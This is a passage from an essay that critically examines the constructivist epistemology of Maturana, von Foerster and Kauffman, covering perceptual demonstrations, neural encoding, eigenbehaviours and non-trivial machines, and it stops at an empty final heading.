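Becerra (2016) reports a dispute about this in *De la autopoiesis a la objetividad*. John Mingers thought that Maturana's conditions matched the critical realism of the philosopher Roy Bhaskar, in which a successful test is a reason to believe that the proposed mechanism exists. Maturana refused to draw that conclusion, so Mingers called him an inconsistent realist. Becerra replies that Maturana, like von Glasersfeld, always left open the possibility that what we experience is an illusion, and so never claimed that any mechanism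 exists. Becerra seems right about Maturana's 1988 papers, though Mingers has a point about the 1978 version of the conditions.

### Standard observers

Maturana called people who use the four conditions "standard observers" and held that scientific statements are valid only among them. Anyone can become one, because people already use these conditions in daily life, though less carefully, as when a driver who suspects a flat battery tries the headlights.

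Becerra compares this with two philosophies of science. The hypothesis and the test recall Karl Popper, although Maturana replaced Popper's appeal to observation with facts that a community agrees on, and said his own criterion was validation, not falsification. The idea that a community sets its own standards recalls Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, until it breaks down. But Kuhn also described how students absorb a paradigm from people with authority over them, while Maturana's consensual coordinations leave out hierarchy, which Becerra considers a deficiency.

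Maturana held that emotions determine what scientists want to explain but do not validate their explanations. On this view, social influences can reach science only through individuals, who carry them from one part of their lives to another. Becerra doubts that Maturana can then describe shared things such as an ideology, or say which social values a science has taken on. It would be hard, for example, to trace the effects of military funding on von Foerster's laboratory by examining the people there one at a time.

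Maturana's further claim about standard observers, that two scientists who disagree in their statements or explanations belong to different consensual communities, is implausible. Physicists have disagreed for decades about how a lightning flash starts, because the electric fields that their instruments record inside clouds seem too weak to break down the air. Some think that ice particles strengthen the field locally, and others think that cosmic rays supply fast electrons. They can disagree about what starts a flash because they share so much, including the journals they read and the measurements they accept.

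### Objectivity in parentheses

The change between 1978 and 1988 rests on an argument about illusions. An angler makes a feathered hook hover over the water like an insect. A trout jumps at it, and the fly turns out to be an illusion only once the hook is in the trout's mouth. Maturana thought that people, too, can tell perceptions from illusions only by referring to other experiences, which they can check only against still others. Agreement among many people doesn't help, because none of them can individually make the distinction without referring to further experiences. He concluded that observers have no basis for any statement about things as they are independently of what observers do.

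He then described two ways of listening to explanations. Someone on the path of objectivity without parentheses takes her own ability to know for granted. She treats an explanation as valid because it refers to something that exists whatever she does, such as matter, energy or God. Someone on the path of objectivity in parentheses asks how a living system came to have that ability. She still talks about tables and clouds, as everybody must, but no longer claims that an independent reality makes her statements valid. Maturana thought that a person's path depends on her emotions, not on an argument.

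On the second path there are many domains of reality, and observers bring about each one by the kind of distinctions they make. They bring about the physical domain, for example, by measuring mass, distance and time. Maturana called these domains together a "multiversa" and described them as equally legitimate but not equally desirable. Two people who disagree may be working in different domains, and each can only invite the other into their own. On the first path there is a single reality, so one of the two must be wrong, and whoever claims access to that reality can require the other to give in. Maturana therefore wrote that without the parentheses "a claim of knowledge is a demand for obedience".

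Maturana's charge that an appeal to objectivity is a demand for obedience has some truth in it. A doctor who tells a patient that his pain isn't real, because the scan shows nothing, is using objectivity to end a conversation. But it was an odd charge to make in Chile under Augusto Pinochet. In 1978 searchers found the bodies of fifteen men in disused lime kilns at Lonquén, outside Santiago. Police had arrested the men in 1973, and officials had lied to their families about what happened to them. Relatives who kept insisting that the police had taken these men, and that they had not come back, were making a claim about what had happened, whatever anyone in power said. They had no power and were not demanding obedience; they were appealing to the facts.

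Maturana opposed the dictatorship, and in *Biology of Language* he wrote that coercive political systems try to suppress people as observers. He also allowed one person to reject another's domain outright, provided she takes responsibility for doing so. But in *Reality* he wrote that every statement is valid in some domain and "none is intrinsically false". The families needed to say that the official accounts were false. Saying that they found them undesirable would have been a much weaker claim. According to Becerra, Maturana's biology offers no way to get from what is desirable to what is valid.

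His charge does not apply to realists who claim only fallible knowledge, either. A physicist who says that lightning is electrical accepts that others could test the claim with an iron rod and correct her.

### Does lightning need an observer?

People who say that knowledge depends on the observer may mean that descriptions depend on us. A statement about lightning, for example, needs somebody to make it. Nobody denies this, and it is all that Maturana's 1970 sentence means by itself.

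They may also mean that the choice of categories depends on us. A lightning flash usually consists of several strokes down the same channel, often three or four, a few hundredths of a second apart. Asked how many times lightning has struck, one meteorologist may count one flash and another four strokes. Neither is wrong, because they are counting different things. But once they have decided what to count, they cannot choose the number. Maturana's texts amply support this reading. He showed the same thing with simple and composite unities, and a realist can accept it.

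The remaining possibility is that the facts themselves depend on us, so that there would be no lightning if nobody distinguished it. This is much harder to believe. Lightning can melt sand into a glassy tube, and geologists have found such tubes in desert sandstone about 250 million years old. The mechanism in the second condition accounts for them, so an explanation that satisfies all of Maturana's requirements implies that lightning struck long before anyone could observe it. He could reply that standard observers give this explanation now, about their present experience of stones. They do, but their explanation is still that lightning struck in the Permian period.

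Maturana nevertheless asserted the third reading more than once. In the postscript to *Biology of Language* he wrote that "we literally create the world in which we live by living it". He added that if nobody performs a distinction, the entity it would specify does not exist, and that an entity has no existence outside the domain of its distinction. "Ontology of Observing" contains much the same claim. Becerra suggests taking Maturana's strongest statements as rhetoric in support of an ethical and political view of science. That is hard to accept for this claim, which appears in a numbered list of basic notions under the heading "Existence".

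Other passages point the other way. Maturana's account of adaptation relies on surroundings with their own dynamics, and in the same *Biology of Language* he compared human beings to pharmacologists who identify a hormone by what it does to a female rabbit. Nobody thinks the changes in the rabbit resemble the hormone, he said, and we too can describe the world only through changes in ourselves. This is a good argument against the idea that knowledge copies the world. But doctors once tested for pregnancy by injecting a woman's urine into a rabbit and examining its ovaries, and the test worked because the hormone was in the urine before the injection. Using a rabbit affects how the doctor describes the hormone, but not whether it is there.

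Recent admirers blur the same distinction. In *Maturana's Ontology of the Observer and Cultural Biology*, Ochoa-Arias, Jerardino-Wiesenborn and Paucar-Caceres (2022) make the hardly controversial point that an observer is necessary for *claiming* that anything exists. They also make the much stronger claim that what the observer does constitutes what we call reality.

In one sentence of "Ontology of Observing", Maturana moved from a claim about what people are entitled to say to a claim about what exists. By putting objectivity in parentheses, he wrote, we accept that "we cannot claim the independent existence of things", and we recognise that a thing "exists only in its distinction". The argument from the trout doesn't support the second claim, because a trout's inability to tell flies from hooks doesn't change how many flies there are. The two claims also conflict. Von Glasersfeld quotes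 Maturana as saying in an interview that "nothing can be said about a transcendental reality". On that principle, Maturana should have declined to say whether undistinguished things exist, because to deny that they exist is to say something about them.

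## Why does von Foerster call the perceived environment our invention?

Maturana wrote that we literally create the world we live in. In *On Constructing a Reality*, von Foerster (1973) put it slightly more carefully, telling a conference of environmental design researchers in Virginia that "the environment as we perceive it is our invention". He introduced this claim with Monsieur Jourdain, the rich tradesman in Molière's play who is delighted to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life. Von Foerster said that some American friends were similarly delighted to discover that they lived in an environment, but had not yet discovered that they were inventing it.

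Von Foerster called his claim outrageous, but the words "as we perceive it" allow a mild reading. He may have meant only that the brain puts together what we perceive, which is the process claim. Or he may have meant the limit claim, that what we perceive gives us no knowledge of an independent world. His four demonstrations, his principle about nerve cells and his sketch of how the brain works support these two readings to very different degrees.

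### Four demonstrations

In the first demonstration, the reader closes the left eye, looks with the right eye at a star on a page that has a black disc some way to the right of it, and moves the page slowly back and forth. At about 12 to 14 inches, the disc vanishes because its image falls on the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye, which has no receptors. Von Foerster stressed that no dark patch appears there. The viewer sees an unbroken page and does not notice that anything is missing.

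Researchers still disagree about how the brain handles the gap at the blind spot. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, the part of the visual cortex that serves the blind spot fills it in using connections from neighbouring cells and feedback from elsewhere in the cortex. Sounds can contribute too. In the "audiovisual rabbit" illusion, two flashes in different places come with three beeps, and people see a third flash in between. *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* reports that the illusion works just as well when the blind spot lies between the two flashes.

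Peli, Goldstein and Jung (2023), in *The Invisibility of Scotomas I*, suggest that people don't notice scotomas, the blind areas that disease or injury causes within the visual field, because the surrounding scene closes up over the gap, not because the brain fills it in. Patients with a small scotoma have reported that one shoulder of the person in front of them looked thinner than the other, and a line that runs through the natural blind spot looks shorter than the same line elsewhere. If this explanation is right, the brain leaves something out, whereas filling in the gap would be invention in a fairly literal sense.

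Scotomas were von Foerster's second demonstration. A person with a bullet or shrapnel wound at the back of the brain sometimes recovers quickly and notices no change in his sight. Weeks later, he begins to lose control of an arm or a leg. Doctors find nothing wrong with his motor system, but they find that he has lost a large part of his visual field. They blindfold him for a month or two, until he learns to rely on the sensors in his muscles and joints instead of on visual cues that no longer exist. Von Foerster's source was the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, who wrote *Visual Field Defects after Penetrating Missile Wounds of the Brain* (1960) with William Battersby and Morris Bender.

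Later studies confirm that many patients are unaware of such losses, though the proportion varies widely. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss*, a systematic review, cites one study in which 62 per cent of patients were unaware of their loss and another in which 19 per cent were. In a third, 16 per cent of 479 patients did not complain of the loss. Peli and colleagues cite a study in which all 50 glaucoma patients rejected a picture that showed their blind areas as black patches.

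This is good evidence that people can lack information without noticing, but that is different from inventing something. We don't see a black region behind our heads, but nobody concludes from this that the brain has invented a scene there. The study with the highest figure attributed most of the unawareness to patients' failure to discover the loss.

In the third demonstration, an experimenter records one spoken word, joins the tape into a loop without a click, and plays it over and over. After 50 to 150 repetitions, listeners abruptly hear a different word, just as clearly. After 10 to 30 more, the word changes again. Von Foerster reported that about 200 people who listened to "cogitate" heard 758 alternatives, including "agitate", "candidate", "Cape Cod you say", "got your pay" and "marmalade".

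Von Foerster cited a 1971 paper by Margaret Naeser and John Lilly. Lilly had found the effect while looping recordings of dolphins that seemed to imitate human speech. In a passage from his autobiography, reproduced in Outsider Theory's *Cogitate This!* (2015), he gave larger numbers than von Foerster, with about 300 listeners and 2,300 alternatives, of which only 300 or so were in a dictionary. Von Foerster and Lilly may have counted different things. Lilly also described how an experimenter could influence what people heard. When a card printed with an alternative was at the edge of their vision, just too far out to read, they heard that word most of the time.

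Psychologists call this the verbal transformation effect. In *Does anybody know a similar study?*, a message to fellow researchers, Warren (2014) wrote that any clearly pronounced word will produce it, and that adding noise makes the changes less frequent. In *Functional coupling between auditory memory and verbal transformations*, Kondo, Hasegawa and colleagues (2024) played looped Japanese words to 45 students, who heard a change about every five seconds. Students who were better at remembering sounds for a few seconds tended to hear fewer changes. One common explanation is that the brain adapts to the word it is hearing, which weakens that interpretation until another replaces it.

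The listener's brain therefore contributes a great deal, but the sound on the tape limits what it can add. *Lexical Influences on Auditory Streaming* reports that when people heard the made-up word "stome" again and again, the "s" seemed to split off after a few seconds as a separate hiss. English speakers pronounce the "t" in "stome" without the usual puff of air, so once the "s" split off, the "t" sounded like a "d" and the listeners heard "dome". Most of the alternatives von Foerster listed likewise share the rhythm of "cogitate" or several of its sounds.

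The fourth demonstration involves a cat with electrodes at eight points along its auditory pathway, from the first cells that receive signals from the ear up to the cortex. Its cage contains a food box with a lever that opens it only while a short tone of about 1,000 hertz is repeating. At first the cat searches at random, and the recordings show no clear response to the tone. Later it inspects the lever, then presses it at once, and finally walks straight to it. By then the whole pathway responds to every beep. Von Foerster concluded that the cat did not perceive the tone until it could interpret it. He credited the recordings to a 1959 paper by F. G. Worden, although the title he gave for it refers to conditioned reflexes "in Man".

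Other recordings support part of this. Hall and Mark (1966), in *Acoustically Evoked Potentials in the Rat During Conditioning*, found that the electrical responses to clicks grew appreciably in rats that had learned to treat the clicks as a signal. But the rats' brains already responded to the clicks before this learning. The cat must also have registered the tone in some way before it understood it, or it could not have learned that the tone went with food.

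Von Foerster could answer that perceiving means grasping, and that a sound is not a tone for the cat until it affects what the cat does. That is a reasonable way to use the word "perceive", but it makes his claim about cats a matter of definition rather than a finding.

### What an illusion presupposes

Von Foerster described the demonstrations as cases in which we see or hear what is not "there", or fail to see or hear what is "there" unless we coordinate sensation with movement. He put "there" in quotation marks, but he still needed the word, because listeners count as mishearing the tape only if somebody knows that the recorded word is still "cogitate", and the disc counts as invisible only if it is still on the page.

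In the 1950s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that there can be false coins only where there are genuine ones. In the same way, people can identify an illusion only by comparing it with perceptions they have reason to trust, so illusions cannot show that all perception is illusory. The French physicist Edme Mariotte, for example, found the blind spot in the 1660s because he trusted what he had seen while dissecting eyes. He noticed that the optic nerve enters to one side of the centre, wondered what would happen to light that fell there, and tested it with paper discs on a wall.

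A constructivist can reply that Mariotte compared some of his experiences with others, never with the wall itself. Maturana said the same of people who discover that they have been deceived. Mariotte saw the disc, moved his gaze and stopped seeing it, then moved his gaze again and saw it. On von Foerster's account, these experiences are correlated, and nothing further confirms any of them.

This correctly describes how Mariotte proceeded, but it undermines the demonstration. If the disc was not on the wall while he could not see it, he was not blind to anything, and the experiment shows only that experiences change when people move their eyes. Von Foerster needed the stronger description, in which the disc stays on the wall, to make his audience feel that they had missed something.

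### "How much", but not "what"

Von Foerster next stated the principle of undifferentiated encoding. A nerve cell's response does not encode the physical nature of its cause. The cell signals only "'how much' at this point on my body, but not 'what'". When a rod, one of the light receptors in the retina, absorbs light, its electrical state changes, which makes cells further along fire faster or slower. Nothing in their firing shows that light was the cause. When something presses on a touch receptor, the receptor sends impulses of equal size, and stronger pressure only makes them come faster.

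As a statement about a single receptor, this is standard physiology. Vision scientists have a similar principle for cones, the receptors used for colour. A cone's response depends on how much light it absorbs, whatever the wavelength, so a dim light of one colour and a bright light of another can affect it identically. But people have three types of cone, which absorb wavelengths in different proportions, so two lights that excite one type equally will usually excite another unequally. By comparing the responses of different types, the brain gets information about wavelength that no single cone can provide.

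Von Foerster concedes even more with the words "at this point on my body". The German physiologist Johannes Müller argued in the 1820s and 1830s that each sensory nerve gives rise to its own kind of sensation, whatever stimulates it. An electric current produces flashes in the eye, noises in the ear and a taste on the tongue. Later physiologists developed this into the idea of labelled lines, in which the active fibres indicate the kind of stimulus to the brain.

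Rods are located where light reaches them and flavours do not, and they respond far more readily to light than to anything else. So a rod's signal of "how much" is good evidence of "what" stimulated it. Pitch works similarly in the inner ear, where high notes mainly affect one end of the cochlea and low notes the other.

Labelled lines can mislead, as when peppermint feels cool at any temperature because certain nerve endings in the skin respond to both cold and menthol. This confirms von Foerster's principle, since the fibre's signal is the same for both causes. But it also looks like a typical case of misrepresentation, in which a signal that usually goes with cold occurs without it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Undifferentiated Encoding* paraphrases von Foerster and adds that the principle makes complete objectivity impossible. This does not follow if the brain can combine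 signals from many places, and von Foerster did not draw that conclusion from the principle in his 1973 lecture.

Von Foerster came closest to answering the objection in a Nuremberg lecture, reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (2003). He said that the brain receives the intensity of a stimulus and its coordinates on the body, and has to compute all the qualities of experience from them. A scientist who knows what is outside the animal and then looks for it in the animal's nerves is cheating, because the animal doesn't have that knowledge. It has to work out what its signals mean by moving and noticing what changes.

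So a constructivist can say that the anatomist can read the labels by tracing a fibre back to an eye or an ear, but the brain has to work them out. Some evidence supports this. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which they had redirected fibres from one eye, soon after birth, into the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. When light reached only this rewired pathway, the adult ferrets responded to it as something seen. The label evidently depends on more than where in the brain a fibre ends.

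Von Foerster's laboratory used a four-dimensional cube, an object nobody had ever handled, to try to show the importance of movement. A computer displayed the cube's three-dimensional projections, which change shape in baffling ways as it turns. People who worked the controls themselves usually realised within 20 to 40 minutes that they were seeing a single object. People who watched an instructor work the controls and heard him explain the geometry took four to eight hours. The experiments were not finished when von Foerster described them, and he did not say how many people took part.

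If these results held up, they would show that acting on something helps a person understand it, but the people who only watched came to understand it too. Both groups were also right, because one set of rules in the computer generated all the shapes. A brain that learns what its signals mean by moving is still finding something out, and what it finds depends on what causes the signals.

### Rewording cognition

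If signals from the senses are so uniform, something has to explain how the brain gets a colourful and varied world out of them. Von Foerster called this the problem of cognition, and he approached it by rewording "cognition" until he had a form that he could use:

1. Cognition is computing a reality.
2. Cognition is computing descriptions of a reality.
3. Cognition is computing descriptions of descriptions of descriptions, and so on.
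4. Cognition is computations of computations of computations, and so on.

Von Foerster used "computing" to mean any operation that transforms or rearranges things or symbols, with or without numbers. Moving the last of the letters A, B, C to the front to get C, A, B is a computation. So is removing the commas to get CAB, or changing the wording from CAB to TAXI. He wrote "a reality" instead of "the reality" to fit his account of seeing and touching a table.

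Von Foerster moved to the second version to answer the objection that no brain computes a wristwatch or a galaxy, though it might compute a description of one. The third version came from neurophysiology. The image on the retina is one description, later cells operate on it to produce another, and after many stages a person may say "here is a table". Since computing a description is itself computing, the fourth version drops descriptions as well. He saw it as an advantage that the unknown term "reality" had disappeared.

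The word "reality" drops out of von Foerster's definition of cognition, but that does not show that cognition can do without reality. In the Nuremberg lecture he called the retinal image a "description of the first order" and said that it projects the exterior world. Descriptions of that description still depend on the exterior world, just as a summary of a summary of a meeting depends on the meeting.

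The best answer is that cognition has no first description. Von Foerster illustrated this with the simplest sensing organs, which he said are found on the surface of some tiny animals. Each has a sensitive tip and a base that contracts. When the concentration of some chemical near the tip changes, the base contracts and the animal moves or changes shape, which changes the concentration at the tip again. In later animals, a fibre connected a separate sensor to a separate muscle. Later still, a cell appeared between the two that senses only the electrical activity of other cells, and brains consist largely of such cells. At every stage, what an animal senses depends partly on what it has just done.

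That is true, but a process without a first step can still take in something new at each step. A bank computes today's balance from yesterday's, and yesterday's from the one before, but each balance also depends on deposits. The chemical near the animal's tip is like a deposit, and von Foerster's formula includes only the balances.

### A hundred thousand to one

Nerve cells affect one another across tiny gaps called synapses. Von Foerster counted about 10,000 billion synapses and only 100 million sensory receptors, and concluded that we are 100,000 times more receptive to changes in our internal environment than in our external one.

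The division is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. The number of synapses is the number of places where cells affect one another, whereas sensitivity is how much a small change at one of those places alters what happens next. A seismograph with one sensor may feed a computer with billions of transistors, but that does not make the instrument billions of times more sensitive to itself than to earthquakes. A single rod can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Many synapses also pass on signals that began at the receptors, so they are as much a part of the brain's contact with the world as of its contact with itself.

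A constructivist can drop the word "receptive" and keep a weaker point, that most of what a nerve cell in the brain receives comes from other cells in the brain. This is true even where one would expect the senses to dominate. Signals from the eye reach the cortex through relay cells in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and only some 5 to 10 per cent of the synapses on these cells come from the eye. The others help to control how much gets through, for instance during sleep. But the proportion of synapses is a poor guide to their influence, since the few from the eye largely determine which patterns of light the relay cells respond to. These are much the same patterns that drive the cells in the retina.

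### How a network computes an edge

Von Foerster's clearest example of neural computing is a network with two rows of cells, the upper row being light receptors. Each receptor has two excitatory contacts with the cell directly below it and one inhibitory contact with each of that cell's two neighbours. A lower cell's response is therefore twice the light on the receptor above it, minus the light on the receptors to the left and right.

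If 5 units of light fall on every receptor, each lower cell gets 10 units of excitation and 5 + 5 units of inhibition. These sum to 0, so the cell does not fire. With 50 units everywhere, the sum is 100 − 50 − 50, which is also 0. The network does not respond to uniform light, however bright. Next, an obstruction covers the three receptors on the left, and both the shadow and the light continue beyond the ends of the row.

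| Receptor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Excitation of the cell below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inhibition from the neighbours | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A cell's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so the third cell is silent too. Only the fourth cell fires, and it lies at the edge of the shadow. If the obstruction moves, a different cell fires. Von Foerster distinguished the operations, which are adding and subtracting, from their organisation, the wiring that lets the network find an edge even though no cell contains an idea of one.

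He claimed that the network computes any spatial variation in the light, whatever its intensity, but it misses steady changes. If the light rises as 2, 4, 6, 8, the cell under the third receptor gets 12 − 4 − 8, which is 0. The intensity also affects the size of the result. The same cell marks the edge in bright and in dim light, but with 50 units it would get 50 instead of 5.

Real eyes contain wiring of this general kind. In the 1950s Keffer Hartline and Floyd Ratliff measured how neighbouring light-sensitive units inhibit one another in the eye of the horseshoe crab. The network therefore supports the process claim well. It gives less support to the idea of invention, because the cell at the border of the shadow is the one that fires, and anyone who knew the wiring could use its firing to find the obstruction.

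A defender of von Foerster can rightly say that the wiring settles which features an animal can pick out. The receptors supply only amounts of light, and "edge" is a distinction the wiring makes. If the same receptors were connected so that each lower cell added up its inputs, the animal would detect brightness instead of edges. The network also discards a difference that matters to a person, since it is silent in both a uniformly bright field and total darkness. But as with strokes and flashes of lightning, once the wiring has settled what the animal detects, it does not settle where the shadow falls.

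### Closed twice

Von Foerster drew an organism as a grid of bundles of nerve cells to show how the parts of the nervous system fit together. The sensory surface is on the left, the muscles are on the right and the pituitary gland is along the bottom. Impulses travelling from left to right cause movement, which in turn affects the senses, as in Maturana's closed network. Impulses travelling down reach the pituitary, which controls much of the body's hormone system. In von Foerster's account, the pituitary releases steroids into the synaptic gaps and so alters how every synapse works. He joined the left edge of the diagram to the right and the top to the bottom to form a doughnut shape.

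Von Foerster's chemistry is slightly off, because the pituitary does not make steroids. One of its hormones causes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, to make the steroid cortisol, which reaches the brain in the blood. There it changes how nerve cells respond, sometimes for hours, and it also reduces further release of the hormone that prompted it. So von Foerster was right that the nervous system acts on its own signals and also on the way it processes them. Few machines of his time did both.

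Events in the world affect both loops. When a dog attacks a person, for example, her cortisol rises, and the second loop then changes how she deals with everything else she sees and hears.

Von Foerster's postulate of cognitive homeostasis added one constraint, that the nervous system organises itself so that it "computes a stable reality". He took this to mean that every organism regulates its own regulation, which was his definition of autonomy. He then argued that autonomy brings responsibility, using the example of a man in a bowler hat who believes that he alone is real, and ended with an ethical and an aesthetic imperative.

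Much of perception fits the postulate. A room seems to stay still even though its image slides across the retina each time the eyes jump, several times a second. But von Foerster's own third demonstration goes against it. The loop of tape repeats exactly the same sound, and the listener's nervous system turns it into a word that keeps changing. Von Foerster could say that stability comes from acting on things, and that a listener in headphones can do nothing to the sound. If so, he would need to explain how a system that computes only on its own computations could arrive at anything stable.

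## How can a closed process produce stable objects?

Von Foerster answered this question in "Objects: Tokens for (Eigen-)Behaviors", a short paper he presented in Geneva in June 1976 for Piaget's eightieth birthday. An animal acts, senses what its action has changed, and acts again. Sometimes this loop settles into a pattern that keeps reproducing itself. Von Foerster called such a pattern an eigenbehaviour, from the German *eigen* ("own"), which mathematicians use for values that belong to a particular operation. He proposed that "object" is our name for this stability.

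When a woman picks up a rubber ball in the dark, her fingers close, her skin registers pressure, and she tightens or loosens her hold. Her grip soon stops changing because it now produces sensations that lead her to keep the same grip. Stern (2010), in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses in Natural Sciences*, quotes von Foerster's view that someone who talks about a ball is talking about the experience that comes from this repeated moving and sensing. On this view, the word "ball" stands for something she knows how to do.

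### An operation that returns its own value

Piaget had described a person's dealings with objects as a cycle. She observes the objects, observes her own actions, coordinates the actions, coordinates the objects, and then observes the objects again. Von Foerster merged the two kinds of observation into one variable, obs, and the two kinds of coordination into one operation, COORD. He conceded that this loses some detail. One turn of the cycle is then

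obs₁ = COORD(obs₀)

and the next turn applies the operation to the result, giving COORD(COORD(obs₀)). If the cycle never stops, the formula becomes an endless row of COORDs, and the starting observation drops out of it. Putting one more COORD in front of an endless row changes nothing, so

obs∞ = COORD(obs∞)

Anything that satisfies this equation is an eigenvalue of the operation, a value that the operation turns into itself.

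Von Foerster's simplest example was the operation "divide by two and add one", or Op(x) = x/2 + 1. He applied it repeatedly, starting from 4 and from 1, but the results approach 2 from any starting number.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.125 |
| Starting from 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.969 |

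Both rows approach 2, because halving 2 and adding 1 gives 2 again, and every step halves the remaining distance. Someone who saw only the settled value could not tell where the process had begun. Von Foerster thought that eigenvalues, like objects, are discrete, stable and separable, and can combine into further eigenvalues, much as breaking a piece of chalk produces pieces of chalk.

### Loops that do not settle

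Many operations do not settle on a stable value when repeated. Starting from 0, repeatedly doubling and adding one gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit. The equation x = 2x + 1 has a solution, −1, but a loop that starts at 0 moves further away from it at every step. So the equation for obs∞ may have a solution that no actual process reaches.

Other loops oscillate. Von Foerster gave the example of repeatedly taking the cosine of a number and raising e (about 2.718) to that power. From most starting numbers, the results end up alternating between roughly 2.445 and 0.464. A value near 1.303 reproduces itself, but the slightest deviation from it grows until the results alternate between the other two. This may help him explain the looped tape, where the word the listener hears keeps changing, because a closed process need not settle into a single state.

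He also showed that an operation can have several eigenvalues or none. "This sentence has … letters" is true if the gap is filled with either "thirty-one" or "thirty-three", but no spelled-out number makes "This sentence is composed of … letters" true.

*A Sharper Image* (2020) works through the operation 1 + 1/x, which leads to the golden ratio, about 1.618, and notes that convergence happens only under certain conditions. The Polish mathematician Stefan Banach stated the best-known condition in 1922. A loop always settles if its operation brings any two values closer together by at least some fixed proportion. (The range of values must also have no gaps, so that the point they close in on exists.) There is then exactly one stable value, and every starting point leads to it. Halving meets the condition because it also halves the distance between any two values, so 10 and 0 become 5 and 0.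 Other loops settle without meeting it. For example, repeatedly taking the square root of any positive number leads to 1.

Closure alone doesn't produce stability. The operation also has to damp differences, and we need to explain why animals have operations that do. The obvious explanation is that an animal whose grip never settled would drop its food. That is a good explanation, but it relies on food, which is outside the closed process.

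### Machines that nobody can work out

Animals, unlike the rule "divide by two and add one", may respond differently to the same thing on different occasions. To describe this, von Foerster distinguished two kinds of machine. By "machine" he meant any fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. One of his examples turns A into B, B into C, C into D and D into A, so anyone who has tried each letter once can predict all its later outputs. He complained that schools try to make children trivial, so that a child asked for two times three says "six" instead of "green" or "that's how old I am".

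A non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes as it works. It may turn the letter A into B now and into D next time, because the first A altered its state. It still follows a fixed rule, but a person who sees only the letters going in and out will have trouble predicting it.

With four letters there are 4⁴, or 256, trivial machines, since each input can lead to any of four outputs. A non-trivial machine can act as a different trivial machine in each of its states, so it can use up to 256 states. Its output table then has 4 × 256 = 1,024 entries, each of which can be any of four letters, so there are 4¹⁰²⁴ possible tables. Von Foerster gave this as about 10⁶²⁰, though it is nearer 10⁶¹⁶. Either number is far larger than the number of atoms in the visible universe, usually put at around 10⁸⁰, and neither includes the possible rules by which one state leads to another.

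Ross Ashby, of the Illinois laboratory, once built a machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and asked some graduate students to work out how it operated. Von Foerster, who worked late, told them to forget it, but they were still filling in tables at six the next morning.

The students failed mainly because they could not see the machine's state and every trial might change it, rather than because of the huge number of possible tables. One answer can eliminate three-quarters of the tables, and if the students could have put the machine into any state they liked, even a table with 1,024 entries would have taken only 1,024 trials. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite series of tests can rule out further, undetected states. Fields, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenforms, Interfaces and Holographic Encoding*, use his theorem to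 argue that every organism is in this position towards its surroundings. Moore also showed that an outsider who knows the maximum number of states can identify the machine's behaviour by a long enough experiment, provided the machine can get from any state to any other. His work therefore rules out certainty about an unknown machine, which realists can accept if they claim only fallible knowledge.

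If the machine's output is connected to its own input, it becomes predictable. The four-letter machine can be in only 1,024 conditions, one for each pairing of a letter with a state. Within 1,024 steps it must return to an earlier condition, and from then on it repeats itself exactly. A person who could never work out the mechanism can watch the cycle and predict what comes next. This is the most persuasive part of von Foerster's case, because it explains how people get on with one another, and with their own brains, without understanding how either works. But he went too far in claiming that eigenbehaviours arise in every operationally closed system. Repeatedly adding one to a number is a closed process, and it never returns to an earlier value. A cycle is guaranteed in machines with a finite number of conditions, but it could be hundreds of steps long, and would then bear little resemblance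 to a stable object such as a ball.

Von Foerster added that nobody can work out the operation from the stable value. Repeated square roots lead to 1, but so do repeated fourth roots and hundredth roots. He suggested that endless versions of the laws of nature might likewise explain the same planetary system. The operation is hidden from someone who has only the stable value, but someone who also sees the earlier values can tell the operations apart. Starting from 16, repeated square roots give 4 and then 2, while repeated fourth roots give 2 and then about 1.19.

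### Kauffman's eigenforms

The American mathematician Louis Kauffman has developed these ideas furthest. He calls the fixed point of an operation an eigenform. His standard example of an operation is drawing a box around whatever is there. Repeating it produces boxes within boxes, and an infinite nest of boxes stays the same when another box is drawn around it. Kauffman (2009), in *Reflexivity and Eigenform*, concludes that every recursion has a fixed point, but adds the word "imaginary" in brackets because nobody can draw infinitely many boxes.

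He also proved that eigenforms exist without using an infinite process. The proof assumes a domain in which everything can act on everything, including itself, and every transformation of the domain is also an element of it. For any transformation F, the domain then contains an element G that makes any x act on itself and applies F to the result, so that Gx = F(xx). Replacing x with G gives GG = F(GG), so F leaves GG unchanged.

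The proof is correct, and it takes only two lines because it assumes so much. Ordinary numbers don't form the kind of domain it assumes, and "add one" has no fixed point among them. In the abstract of his talk *Eigenform*, Kauffman called it "enlightening and frustrating" that at this level every recursion has a fixed point. If every operation has an eigenform, we learn nothing special about perception from the fact that it has them. As Fields and colleagues point out, the proof also doesn't determine which eigenforms there will be. They suggest that the objects we see encode how our actions will affect our survival, in the way that icons on a computer screen show what a user can do and hide the circuits.

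Recent formal work still treats the observer as essential. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes an eigenform as a token for a stable pattern that an observer picks out. This leaves open how a pattern comes to have a token. A thermostat and a room also settle into a pattern, but the thermostat produces no token for it. Rocha (1996), in *Eigenbehavior and Symbols*, argued that self-organisation alone is not enough and that the theory needs a full account of symbols, including what they mean.

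Kauffman's view of reality is also surprisingly moderate. He says that thinking differently about a brick wall will not let anybody walk through it. The wall is solid relative to what a human body can do, but for a neutrino, a particle that passes through most matter, there would be no wall. In an introductory essay, also called *Eigenform*, he writes that the view is "not to deny an underlying reality" from which objects come.

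### What sets the stable value?

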